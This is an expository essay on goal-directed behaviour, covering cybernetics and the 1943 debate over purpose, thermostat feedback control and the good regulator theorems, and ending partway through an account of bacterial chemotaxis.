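# Goal-Directed Behaviour: How Goals, Evaluation Functions and Feedback Loops Work Together

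## What a goal, an evaluation function and a feedback loop are

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards an outcome and changes course when something gets in the way. A cat chasing a mouse, a person reaching for a cup and some machines all behave this way. Biologists, psychologists, engineers and philosophers study such behaviour. It long embarrassed scientists, because explaining the cat's chase by the capture that follows seems to make a later event cause an earlier one.

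Engineers built machines of this sort long before anyone had a theory of them. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a book chapter on their history, starts with a water clock built in the third century BC by Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria. It then describes the governor that James Watt invented in 1788 to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. A theory came in the 1940s, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a few colleagues proposed to study such machines and living things in the same terms. Wiener called the field cybernetics, from a Greek word for steersmanship. The approach is still in use. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether the action is working.

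Descriptions of goal-directed behaviour usually involve a goal, an evaluation function and a feedback loop. A goal is the outcome, or set of outcomes, towards which a system directs its behaviour. An evaluation function is any rule that scores states, actions or results as better or worse. A feedback loop carries the effects of a system's action back to the system, where they influence what it does next. Even very simple cases make it doubtful that every goal-directed system must contain all three as separate parts.

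### Steering a bicycle

Suppose a cyclist on a straight road wants to keep the front wheel 100 cm from the kerb. A goal like this, which specifies one value for one variable, is called a set point. The wheel's distance from the kerb is the controlled variable. A disturbance is anything other than the cyclist's own action that moves the controlled variable away from its set point, such as a gust of wind that pushes the bicycle outwards.

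A gust has just pushed the wheel out to 130 cm from the kerb. The cyclist sees this (sensing). The error is the set point minus the distance, 100 − 130 = −30 cm (comparing). The minus sign means that the bicycle is too far out, so the cyclist turns the handlebars a little towards the kerb (acting). A second later the cyclist sees that the wheel is at 120 cm. The error has shrunk to −20 cm, so the next turn of the handlebars is gentler. Nobody does this subtraction consciously; the numbers describe what the eyes, nerves and arms do together.

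This is negative feedback, in which the sensed error drives actions that reduce it. In positive feedback, the actions increase the error, as when a bicycle too far out steers further out. Positive feedback also makes a microphone howl when it is too near its own loudspeaker. A cyclist who shut both eyes and turned the handlebars through a memorised sequence would be acting open-loop, because nothing would correct the action before it ended. This would work until a gust of wind pushed the bicycle off course.

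An article in the computer magazine Byte (1979) describes a driver on a straight road on a March day, when the wind changes speed and direction every five minutes. It also raises the question of how someone can do the same thing by doing something different. Through the feedback loop, the driver's arm movements vary with the wind, and that variation keeps the car in the same position on the road.

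A system doesn't need a mind to have a goal, an evaluation function and a feedback loop. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses the tank of a flush toilet as an example. After a flush, the water level falls, and a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water comes in, the float rises and the valve closes, so the valve's opening indirectly causes its own closing. The set point is the position of the float on the link that joins it to the valve, and anyone can change it by hand. The same piece of hardware does the sensing, comparing and acting, so the tank has no separate step for comparing two numbers.

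### Four ways of scoring

Error suits goals that are set as a single number. Writers on decision-making and learning more often use utility, reward or value. The cyclist's goal can be expressed in all four ways, and small numbers show how they differ.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes, and preferred gambles over outcomes, score higher. Suppose the cyclist's utility is minus the distance in centimetres between the wheel and its proper line at the end of a manoeuvre. The cyclist can make a gentle correction that is certain to end 20 cm off the line, or a sharp swerve with an even chance of ending exactly on the line or 30 cm off it. The swerve has the higher expected utility, ½ × 0 + ½ × (−30) = −15, compared with −20 for the gentle correction. If the utility is instead minus the square of the distance, the gentle correction scores higher, at −400 compared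 with −450 for the swerve. Both functions put the best position at 100 cm and rank nearer positions above farther ones, but they rank the risky option differently, and a set point alone doesn't determine which ranking is right for the cyclist.

Reward is the score that an agent, or the process that trains it, receives at one step. For a cyclist following a line, each step could last one second, with a reward of −1 for every 10 cm off the line at the end of it. A cyclist who starts 30 cm off the line and moves 10 cm closer each second receives −2, then −1, then 0, a total of −3. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state or an action. For this cyclist, looking three seconds ahead, the scores are as follows.

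| Distance from kerb | Error | Reward on arriving there | Value from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 cm | −30 cm | −3 | −3 |
| 120 cm | −20 cm | −2 | −1 |
| 110 cm | −10 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 100 cm | 0 cm | 0 | 0 |

At 110 cm the reward is −1 but the value is 0, because the cyclist will be on the line a second later and will lose no more reward. Value also depends on the policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A cyclist who never corrects stays at 130 cm and receives −3 every second, which makes the value of that position −9. Animals and computer programs can learn to estimate value from experience.

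The sign of an error shows which way to turn, but a reward of −3 could mean that the wheel is 30 cm too far from the kerb or 30 cm too close to it. A system that has only the score must find the right direction by trying different actions, or by using a model, an internal representation of the world, to predict where each action would lead. But scores, unlike errors, can express goals that have no set point. For example, a cyclist who wants to arrive as early as possible has no target time from which to calculate an error, but can still rank arriving at 10:00 above arriving at 10:15.

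### Correcting an action and changing a policy

During the ride, feedback corrects an action under way. The cyclist steers by a fixed rule, say two degrees of handlebar for every 10 cm of error. After the ride, feedback can change the rule itself. If two degrees made the bicycle weave, the cyclist may try one degree on the next ride. The number of degrees per centimetre is the gain, which is how strongly a controller responds to a given error. Changing the gain changes the policy.

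A system can have either kind of feedback without the other. A darts player cannot steer a dart after letting go of it, but can respond to a miss on the left by aiming the next throw further right. A toilet tank corrects its water level for decades without getting any better at it. Saying only that a system uses feedback is therefore ambiguous, and this ambiguity causes a problem in the most influential paper on the subject.

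### The argument of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out to make purpose a usable scientific term. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between the present state and an intended one.

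Rosenblueth and colleagues examine only an object's inputs and outputs and leave its internal structure aside. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and they divide it step by step. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, and random if not. Purposeful behaviour may or may not include feedback from the goal along the way. Behaviour with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source to which it reacts, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

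"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Not every machine has a goal. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement heads for no particular final condition. A gun can be used for a definite purpose, but it can equally well be fired at random. The paper treats a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism differently because the pursuit of a goal is intrinsic to how it works. It also argues that purpose, at least in voluntary action, is more than an observer's interpretation. A person who decides to take a drink of water selects the purpose, and the movements follow without the person commanding particular muscles to contract in a particular order.

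People remember the paper for its claim that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." It argues that an object can attain a goal only if some signals from the goal direct it at some time. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the old philosophical word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by its own error, so their usage doesn't imply that the future acts on the present. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that causes in the loop have their effects in the present but run in a circle.

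Feedback can also disrupt the behaviour it guides. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot as it follows the light to one side. This produces an even stronger signal to turn back, so the machine overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with a patient who has a disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious movement disorder at rest, but when he or she tries to drink from a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, the comparison began with the machines, when Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot in this way and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues tentatively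 suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity between the two patterns of swinging is weak evidence for that, but it does show how a feedback loop can fail even when the goal and the senses are intact.

### The snake's strike

Rosenblueth and colleagues claim that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but a few lines away they include a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. If the claim were true as it stands, that class would be empty, yet they give examples of it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses would probably have no time to travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles before the movement is over. Someone may also set a machine to hit a shining object although the machine cannot detect light.

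Nahas suggests that "feedback" means different things in the two passages. On this reading, all purposeful behaviour starts with a signal from the goal, but only teleological behaviour is steered by such signals throughout. This fits the snake, which saw the frog before it struck, but not the machine, which never received a signal from its target because only the person who aimed it saw the target. A signal that merely starts a movement also doesn't fit the paper's own definition of negative feedback, under which the remaining margin of error controls the behaviour.

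The examples support a weaker claim, that information about the goal has to enter the process at some point before the action ends, possibly through whoever built or aimed the device. Misses could also correct later attempts, as they do for the darts player, but the 1943 classification has no category for that slower loop. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the position of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who gave feedback an even smaller role. Mayr held that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise, but that the essential thing is a program that exists beforehand and starts the process.

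### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised almost everything in the paper, including its definition of behaviour, under which a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. Two of his counterexamples, as Nahas reports them, challenge the idea of a final condition. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, its hands have reached a definite correlation in time with another event, so by the paper's definition the clock has acquired a purpose by stopping. Rosenblueth and colleagues had offered the roulette wheel as a device built for purposelessness, but under their definition, adding a weight to the wheel would make it purposeful.

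Other objections concern where the goal is. Signals can come from a goal only if it exists, but King Arthur's knights sought the Holy Grail, which may not exist, and a growing organism heads for an adult form that does not exist yet. Taylor argued that even the torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship, not the ship itself. Nahas quotes the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who had already pointed out in 1918 that a creature can keep hunting for a pin when there is no pin. *Intentional Inexistence*, a discussion of the philosopher Franz Brentano, gives the example of Diogenes, who could have looked for an honest man whether or not there was one to find. Brentano held that only mental phenomena have objects in this way, which would mean that a torpedo could not seek something that may not exist, as the knights did.

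Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that there seemed to be "little, if anything" to which Taylor did not object. They maintained that purpose must be recognisable in the act itself, without studying the acting object's structure or speculating about it. They gave the example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. They made a concession on the weighted roulette and, according to Nahas, revised the classification to admit passive purposeful behaviour, with the roulette and the compass needle as instances. This is consistent, but a definition that includes compass needles no longer separates things that pursue a goal from things that merely settle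 into a position. The car example is persuasive only because the man being followed is there, so it doesn't help explain a search for something that may not exist, such as the Grail.

Taylor described negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing, which leaves out the goal. The 1943 definition includes a margin of error, which has to be measured against a standard. Much of the dispute is about where that standard is.

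In the toilet tank, the goal is specified inside the device by the float's setting, which answers part of the objection. If the float is set so high that the valve would close only at a level above the overflow drain, water keeps pouring in and running out through the drain. The water never reaches the level that would shut the valve, yet the behaviour has a definite direction, which anyone can read from the float's position and change by moving it. The signal comes from the water rather than the goal, and its effect depends on a setting that was there before the water began to rise, so nothing works backwards in time.

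Goals that a system never reaches are then no special problem. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, notes that in analyses in the cybernetic tradition, a system only has to approach its goal or oscillate around it. The cyclist never comes to rest at 100 cm but is still steering for it. The stopped clock does not count as goal-directed, because it contains no setting for midnight and nothing brings the hands back if someone pushes them on by an hour.

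This means giving up the 1943 method of identifying purpose without looking inside the system, which seems acceptable. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and later critics had mainly attacked the black-box assumptions and the word "teleological", and that both sides largely took the concept of feedback for granted.

An internal set point does not solve every problem Taylor raised. A set point is a value of something the device can sense, and the Grail is not such a value. A knight seeking the Grail needs a description good enough to recognise it. The torpedo raises a different problem. Its mechanism contains something like a setting for "target dead ahead", but sinking the ship is part of the navy's plans and is not represented in the torpedo. Looking inside a device may therefore reveal a different goal from the one its makers had in mind.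 The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas cites, thought the cybernetic account went wrong over such machines by confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

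## A thermostat and its target temperature

A room thermostat is a simpler case than the torpedo, because its setting is also the result its owner wants. If someone turns the dial to 20 °C, that is the set point. The controlled variable is the room's temperature, and the disturbances are the weather, open windows and anything else outside the loop that warms or cools the room. One common kind of thermostat never quite brings the room to 20 °C, however long it runs.

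### One room in numbers

Suppose that an unheated room settles at the outside temperature, and that each unit of heating raises the settled temperature by one degree:

room temperature = outside temperature + units of heating

If an owner leaves the heater at 15 units, the temperature indoors is 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, but only 10 °C when it is −5 °C outside. This is open-loop heating, and a fixed setting gives the right indoor temperature in only one kind of weather.

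Under proportional control, the heating equals the error multiplied by the gain. With a gain of 4, the heater gives four units for every degree by which the room falls short of 20 °C. If T is the settled room temperature and T_out the temperature outside, then

T = T_out + 4 × (20 − T), so 5T = T_out + 80.

The room settles at 17 °C when it is 5 °C outside and at 15 °C when it is −5 °C outside. A ten-degree fall in the outside temperature now cools the room by two degrees instead of ten, but the room is too cold in both cases.

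The room would not settle at 20 °C even with more time, because at that temperature the error would be zero, the heater would be off and the room would cool. Holding the room at 17 °C on the milder day takes 12 units of heat, and this thermostat supplies 12 units only when the error is 3 °C. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) derives a general formula for such errors. Applied to this room, it shows that a gain of k leaves 1/(1 + k) of the error there would be without heating. A gain of 4 leaves a fifth of that error, which is 3 °C out of 15 °C on the milder day and 5 °C out of 25 °C on the colder one. A gain of 9 would leave a tenth, and no finite gain would eliminate the error.

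An installer could add a constant 15 units to the output calculated from the error. The room would then reach 20 °C on the milder day, but only 18 °C on the colder one. According to Åström and Murray, early controllers had such an adjustment, called the reset value, which operators set by hand. To set it correctly, an operator had to know exactly how strongly the system responded, and any later disturbance made the setting wrong again.

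### Integral control

Integral control makes this adjustment automatically. The controller keeps a running total of the error and adds heating in proportion to that total. While the room is too cold, the total keeps growing, so the heating keeps rising.

To follow this hour by hour, suppose the room's temperature moves towards its settled value at one degree an hour for every degree between the two. The proportional gain is still 4, and the integral part adds four units of heating for each degree of error that lasts an hour. It is 5 °C outside, and the room is at 17 °C when someone switches the integral part on.

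| Hours | Room temperature | Heating from present error | Heating from accumulated error | Total heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 °C | 12.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 18.5 °C | 5.8 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 19.5 °C | 2.2 | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 19.8 °C | 0.8 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 20.0 °C | 0.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Eventually the accumulated error supplies all 15 units. If the outside temperature drops to −5 °C, the same process raises this to 25 units, without anyone having entered either figure.

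Åström and Murray give a short proof that integral feedback always removes the error if the system settles. Suppose the temperature and the heating have both become constant. If a constant error remained, the running total of the error would keep growing, and so would the heating. But the heating is constant, so the error must be zero. The proof doesn't require every unit of heating to have the same effect, or the room to keep the same properties over time. Proportional-integral control is very widely used in industry, and biologists also find integral feedback in living cells, where they call it perfect adaptation.

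The condition that the system settles matters. A heater with a maximum of 20 units cannot supply the 25 that the colder day requires, so the room stays at 15 °C while the running total of the error grows. When the weather turns mild, the heater stays at full power until the room has been too warm for long enough to bring the total back down. Engineers call this windup. A faulty sensor reading causes a different failure. If a thermostat hangs above a lamp and reads three degrees too high, integral control will bring the reading to 20 °C and the room to 17 °C. The set point and the error calculation are fine, but the feedback signal is wrong.

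### Delay and oscillation

A higher gain leaves a smaller error, and in the room described so far even an enormous gain would do no harm, because the thermostat responds to the current temperature without delay. But real radiators take time to warm up, and warm air takes time to reach the sensor, so part of the response is to an error that no longer exists.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the thermostat reads the temperature, sets the heater, and then waits until the room has settled before it takes another reading. It is 5 °C outside, the gain is 4 and the room is at 16 °C. The error is 4 °C, so the thermostat sets the heater to 16 units, which take the room to 21 °C. The room is now too warm, so the heater goes off and the room falls to 5 °C. The error is now 15 °C, so the thermostat tries to set the heater to 60 units. If the heater can give only 30, the room goes to 35 °C, the heater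 goes off again, and the temperature keeps alternating between 5 °C and 35 °C. Each change in the heating is four times as large as the change in temperature that prompted it, and the next reading comes too late to stop it. With a gain of ½ the swings would die out, but the room would settle at 10 °C.

A thermostat that takes readings continuously can use a higher gain k, but delay still limits how high. If every reading is d hours old, the deviation x from the settled temperature changes at the rate −x(t) − k·x(t − d). For gains above 1, swings stay the same size when d = arccos(−1/k)/√(k² − 1) and grow when d is larger. This threshold is about 28 minutes for a gain of 4 and 13 minutes for a gain of 8.

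Åström and Murray work through a system with three lags in a row. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, but the output swings more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. Integral control has the same trade-off. Boyd's lecture *Integral action* compares several integral gains for a heated plate. A low gain takes a long time to remove the error, while one that is too high causes oscillation or even instability. The overshooting that Rosenblueth and colleagues compared with purpose tremor is a failure of the same kind. With the simplest household thermostats, which only switch the heating on and off, the temperature always swings slightly around the set point.

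### Whether the thermostat maximises a utility

A thermostat could behave exactly like an agent that compares possible settings and picks the best one, even though no part of it makes that comparison. Control theory makes it possible to check whether the two behave the same way.

Let x be the room's deviation from its target, and assume that something, such as a correct reset value, already supplies the steady heating that holds the room there. Let u be any heating above or below that steady amount. With x′ for the rate at which x changes, the room obeys

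x′ = −x + u.

A deviation x from the target temperature fades by itself, and extra heating u raises the temperature. A hypothetical agent incurs a penalty of q·x² + r·u² at each moment, where q is the weight on squared error and r is the weight on squared effort. Its utility is minus the total penalty over all future time.

If the agent uses a gain of K, then u = −Kx and x′ = −(1 + K)x, so a deviation that starts at x₀ shrinks exponentially. Adding up the running cost gives

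total cost = x₀² × (q + rK²) / (2(1 + K)).

A low gain lets the error linger and a high gain wastes effort. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to K is zero, which gives rK² + 2rK − q = 0, and therefore

K = −1 + √(1 + q/r).

For K to be 4, the square root must be 5 and q/r must be 24. A thermostat with a gain of 4 does what an agent would choose if it weighted squared error 24 times as heavily as squared effort. With q = 24 and r = 1, the total cost of a one-degree deviation is 4 at a gain of 4, compared with 4.125 at a gain of 3 and about 4.083 at a gain of 5. We can infer only the ratio of the weights from the behaviour, because multiplying the whole cost by a positive constant doesn't alter the problem, as the textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* notes.

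No cleverer rule would beat proportional control here. The running cost can be rewritten as

24x² + u² = (u + 4x)² − (the rate of change of 4x²).

If the deviation eventually disappears, the last part contributes 4x₀² over all future time, whatever the agent does. The squared part is never negative, and it stays at zero only if u = −4x.

The assumption about steady heating affects the target that the calculation gives. A plain proportional thermostat has no such supply, so on the milder day it settles at 17 °C with 12 units of heating. It still behaves as u = −4x near that temperature, if x is the deviation from 17 °C and u is the departure from 12 units. The calculation then gives the imaginary agent a target of 17 °C on the milder day and 15 °C on the colder day, although the dial reads 20 °C on both.

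An observer could avoid this by supposing that the agent penalises all heating, not just departures from a steady level. An agent with a target of 20 °C that weighted squared error 4 times as heavily as squared heating would settle on 12 units of heating on the milder day and 20 on the colder one, as the thermostat does. But its best response to a brief chill would have a gain of about 1.2, compared with the thermostat's 4. The settled temperatures alone are therefore poor evidence of what a controller is optimising.

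Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had posed the general question of how to work back from a policy to the criteria that make it optimal. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*, answered it for linear feedback in systems with one control input. Subject to some technical conditions, a stable feedback law minimises some quadratic cost of this kind exactly when

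|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω,

where L describes how a regular oscillation changes on one trip round the loop. Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance at each frequency by the quantity on the left, so the condition means that feedback must not amplify a disturbance at any frequency.

In the one-variable room, every gain of zero or more passes this test. A gain of −½ fails, since it makes the heater give half a unit of extra heat for every degree the room is too warm. The room still returns to its target, because x′ = −½x, but more slowly than if the heater did nothing. The formula gives q/r = −¾, which would mean that errors counted in the agent's favour.

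A thermostat can also work sensibly without minimising any quadratic cost. Suppose the thermostat with a gain of 4 controls a radiator that warms up as slowly as the room does. The system is stable, but feedback amplifies any disturbance with a period shorter than about 3.6 hours. An agent that minimised a quadratic cost and could sense the radiator would turn the heater down when the radiator was already hot, because that heat would soon reach the room. The thermostat responds only to the room's temperature, so no choice of weights on the room, the radiator and the effort makes its rule the best one.

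Saying that a thermostat maximises a utility adds very little when there is only one variable, because the description fits a controller with almost any reasonable gain. With more variables the description can be false, which makes it a substantial claim. The device does not contain the utility in either case, and the evaluation it carries out is a subtraction.

### The good regulator theorem

The best gain was calculated using a model of the room, but the finished thermostat needs only the number 4. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) seemed to rule out regulation without a model. They said their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they applied it to brains as well as machines.

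In their set-up, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, and it is zero if the same thing always happens. If the two kinds of weather are equally common, a fixed 15 units of heating leaves the room at 20 °C half the time and 10 °C the other half, so the entropy is one bit. A thermostat that measured the outside temperature and supplied 20 − T_out units would reduce the entropy to zero.

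Conant and Ashby's proof starts with an optimal regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two different ways. If the two responses led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy further by always using the one whose outcome was already more likely overall, which is impossible if it is optimal. Both responses must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can drop one of them without changing the outcome. Repeating this for every state leaves a regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean this function. For the thermostat with the outdoor sensor, the function is 20 − T_out.

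Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth thought the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any in mathematics. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, and call these unnecessarily complex. An example would be a thermostat that tossed a coin to choose between two identical heaters. The function from the system's state to the regulator's action can also be constant. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball drops into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is a constant function of the hole's position,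 so it models nothing.

Using entropy raises a separate problem, because a room that is always at 12 °C scores as well as one that is always at 20 °C. A commenter on Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a regulator that counts as good because it ensures that the streets are always full of garbage. Someone replies that one can construct an outcome variable whose entropy is lowest when expected utility is highest, but later concedes that the 1970 proof doesn't cover this construction. The construction works only because the goal is built into the choice of variable.

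The theorem also explains little about ordinary thermostats, which sense the room's temperature but not the weather. Conant and Ashby call this regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose skin sensors detect the cold and whose blood temperature rises without falling first. Their theorem formally covers regulation by error too, but the result is trivial there, because a proportional thermostat is wired to make its heating a function of the room's temperature.

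### The internal model principle

In the mid-1970s Francis and Wonham proved a stricter result, the internal model principle, for linear control systems. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extends it to a much wider class of systems. Under this principle, a controller that regulates perfectly must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to follow or resist. These are the dynamics of a source such as the weather, not of the room.

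The integral thermostat contains a copy of the law that governs steady weather, namely that the rate of change is zero. Once the error is gone, the running total stays constant with no further input. Its value also corresponds to the outside temperature. A total of 15 units means that it is 5 °C outside, and 25 units means −5 °C, so someone could read the outside temperature from a thermostat that has no outdoor sensor. But if an open window reduces the effect of each unit of heating to 0.8 of a degree, the total settles at 18.75 units when it is 5 °C outside, and the same reader would wrongly conclude that it was 1.25 °C.

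If the outside temperature rises and falls by 5 °C over 24 hours, the room temperature still swings by about 0.3 °C either side of its target under the integral thermostat. To remove the swing completely, a linear controller would need a copy of the daily cycle, in the form of an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period.

Wonham's general proof needs four assumptions. Whatever state the whole system starts in, it must end up following the outside signal. Regulation must then be perfect. The outside world may affect the controller only when there is an error. Differences in the outside signal must produce differences in the controller's states. Wonham also proves that if regulation stays perfect when the system's properties vary widely enough, the controller must use error feedback. For example, with the window open, a thermostat that relied on the formula 20 − T_out would still give 15 units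 on the milder day, and the room would drop to 17 °C. The integral thermostat would bring it back to 20 °C.

The principle does not apply to a proportional thermostat with a gain of 4, because its regulation is imperfect. Thobani objects that even where the principle does apply, its idea of a model is too permissive. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring changes with the height of the ground under the wheel, and Thobani argues that the spring meets the formal criteria although it models nothing. On this view, a real model makes predictions that represent something in the target system and that an agent can use. The running total comes closer to this than the spring does, because it amounts to a standing prediction that the weather will stay the same, and the heater's output depends on it. Still, it is a single number combined with a single fixed assumption.

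### Two theorems from 2025

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that holds for every good regulator, whether or not its regulation is perfect. They start with a good set, which contains the states that count as success, such as those with a room temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C. A device is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of joint states of device and environment that the system never leaves once it is in one of them.

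Suppose an on-off thermostat controls a room in steady weather. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The heater switches off at 23 °C and on at 20 °C. Once the cycle is running, the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C whenever the heater is on, and at 21, 22 or 23 °C whenever it is off. An observer can therefore interpret each heater state as a belief that the room is at one of the corresponding temperatures. With each reading, these beliefs change as a reasoner's would if the reasoner were allowed to forget details. Virgo and colleagues proved that every good regulator has such an interpretation and that, conversely, any device with such an interpretation that keeps its goal satisfied is a good regulator.

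The theorem assumes discrete time and no randomness, but the device need not sense everything in its environment. The theorem is so general because an observer may attribute the "model" to the device, and another observer may attribute a different one. Virgo and colleagues accept that even a doorstop has a model in this sense, but they call it trivial because a doorstop has only one state and its single belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme. The on-off thermostat, with two beliefs, is much closer to the doorstop. As Virgo and colleagues say, the theorem therefore gives engineers no reason to build a model first. Other researchers, however, have looked for richer models in agents trained on many tasks.

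Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a model by shared information. The complexity of a record, such as a list of temperatures, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A regulator is good if the record is simpler with the regulator on than with it off, and the difference in bits is Δ. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world. Ruffini writes M for the number of bits saved and proves that, given the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

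C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. Every bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it very likely that the regulator carries information about the world.

The theorem treats the world and the regulator as deterministic programs that run for a fixed time, and it assigns shorter programs a higher prior probability. It requires neither linear behaviour nor perfect regulation. Ruffini counts a simple on-off thermostat as having a very compressed model of the room and its surroundings, although it lacks the integrator that the internal model principle requires for perfect regulation. No program can calculate the complexity exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating it with ordinary file-compression methods. As with entropy, a constant error compresses about as well as no error, so a low complexity estimate does not show that the room is at the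 right temperature.

Inferring a model from a large Δ also has a problem. A year of hourly outside temperatures might take 10,000 bits to describe, while the nearly flat record of a well-heated room might take a few hundred. If the thermostat's program is also a few hundred bits long, it can share at most that much information with the world, so M falls short of Δ by thousands of bits. The formula therefore makes this pairing of thermostat and world extremely improbable, even though both are ordinary. This is consistent with the theorem, because its starting probabilities already make any world with complicated weather extremely improbable, but it undermines the inference from good regulation to a detailed model. A small thermostat can cancel the effects of a year of unpredictable weather because its sensor detects them as they happen.

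## A bacterium swimming towards food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* drifts towards food, even though it contains no setting for the food's location comparable to a thermostat's setting for the desired temperature. Biologists call movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis, and they understand it in *E. coli* better than almost any other behaviour.

The cell swims by spinning its flagella, long filaments that each have a motor at the base. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a nearly straight line for about a second. This movement is called a run. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, random direction.

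The cell cannot choose that direction, and it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. Instead, it swims for a while and detects whether an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is becoming more concentrated. If so, it tends to swim longer before tumbling. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) points out that the cell can do this knowing only the changes it has recently encountered, not the overall gradient.

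### Drift from unequal runs

Suppose a cell swims at 20 µm/s along a line, and its runs last 1.1 s on average when it is heading up the gradient and 1.0 s when it is heading down. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculate drift as the speed times the difference between the two run times, divided by the total time. Ignoring tumbles, this gives

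drift = 20 × (1.1 − 1.0) / (1.1 + 1.0) ≈ 0.95 µm/s.

A tumble of 0.1 s after each run would lower the cell's average speed up the gradient from 0.95 to 0.87 µm/s. At 0.95 µm/s, the cell takes about 17 minutes to move 1 mm up the gradient, a distance it could cover in 50 seconds by swimming straight.

For much of that time, the random scatter in the bacterium's position is larger than its drift. If run times vary randomly around their averages, as they do in real cells, the typical scatter after 100 seconds is about 290 µm, three times the drift of 95 µm. But drift grows in proportion to time, while scatter grows only with the square root of time, so after about 15 minutes the drift is larger.

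### From receptor to motor

Clusters of receptor proteins in the cell's membrane bind the attractant and control CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that adds phosphate groups to other molecules). CheA passes phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active within a tenth of a second, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running. Another protein, CheZ, constantly removes the phosphate from CheY, which stops old signals from lingering.

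With this pathway alone, tumbling would depend on the concentration itself. A cell in a rich spot would rarely tumble, whichever way it swam, and a cell in a poor spot would tumble far too often.

A slower process prevents this. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. When the attractant increases, receptor activity drops at once. CheB then removes fewer methyl groups, so they accumulate, and activity returns to its earlier level over roughly 1 to 30 seconds. Because the methylation level lags behind the concentration, it acts as the cell's memory, and receptor activity depends on how the present concentration compares with that of a few seconds ago.

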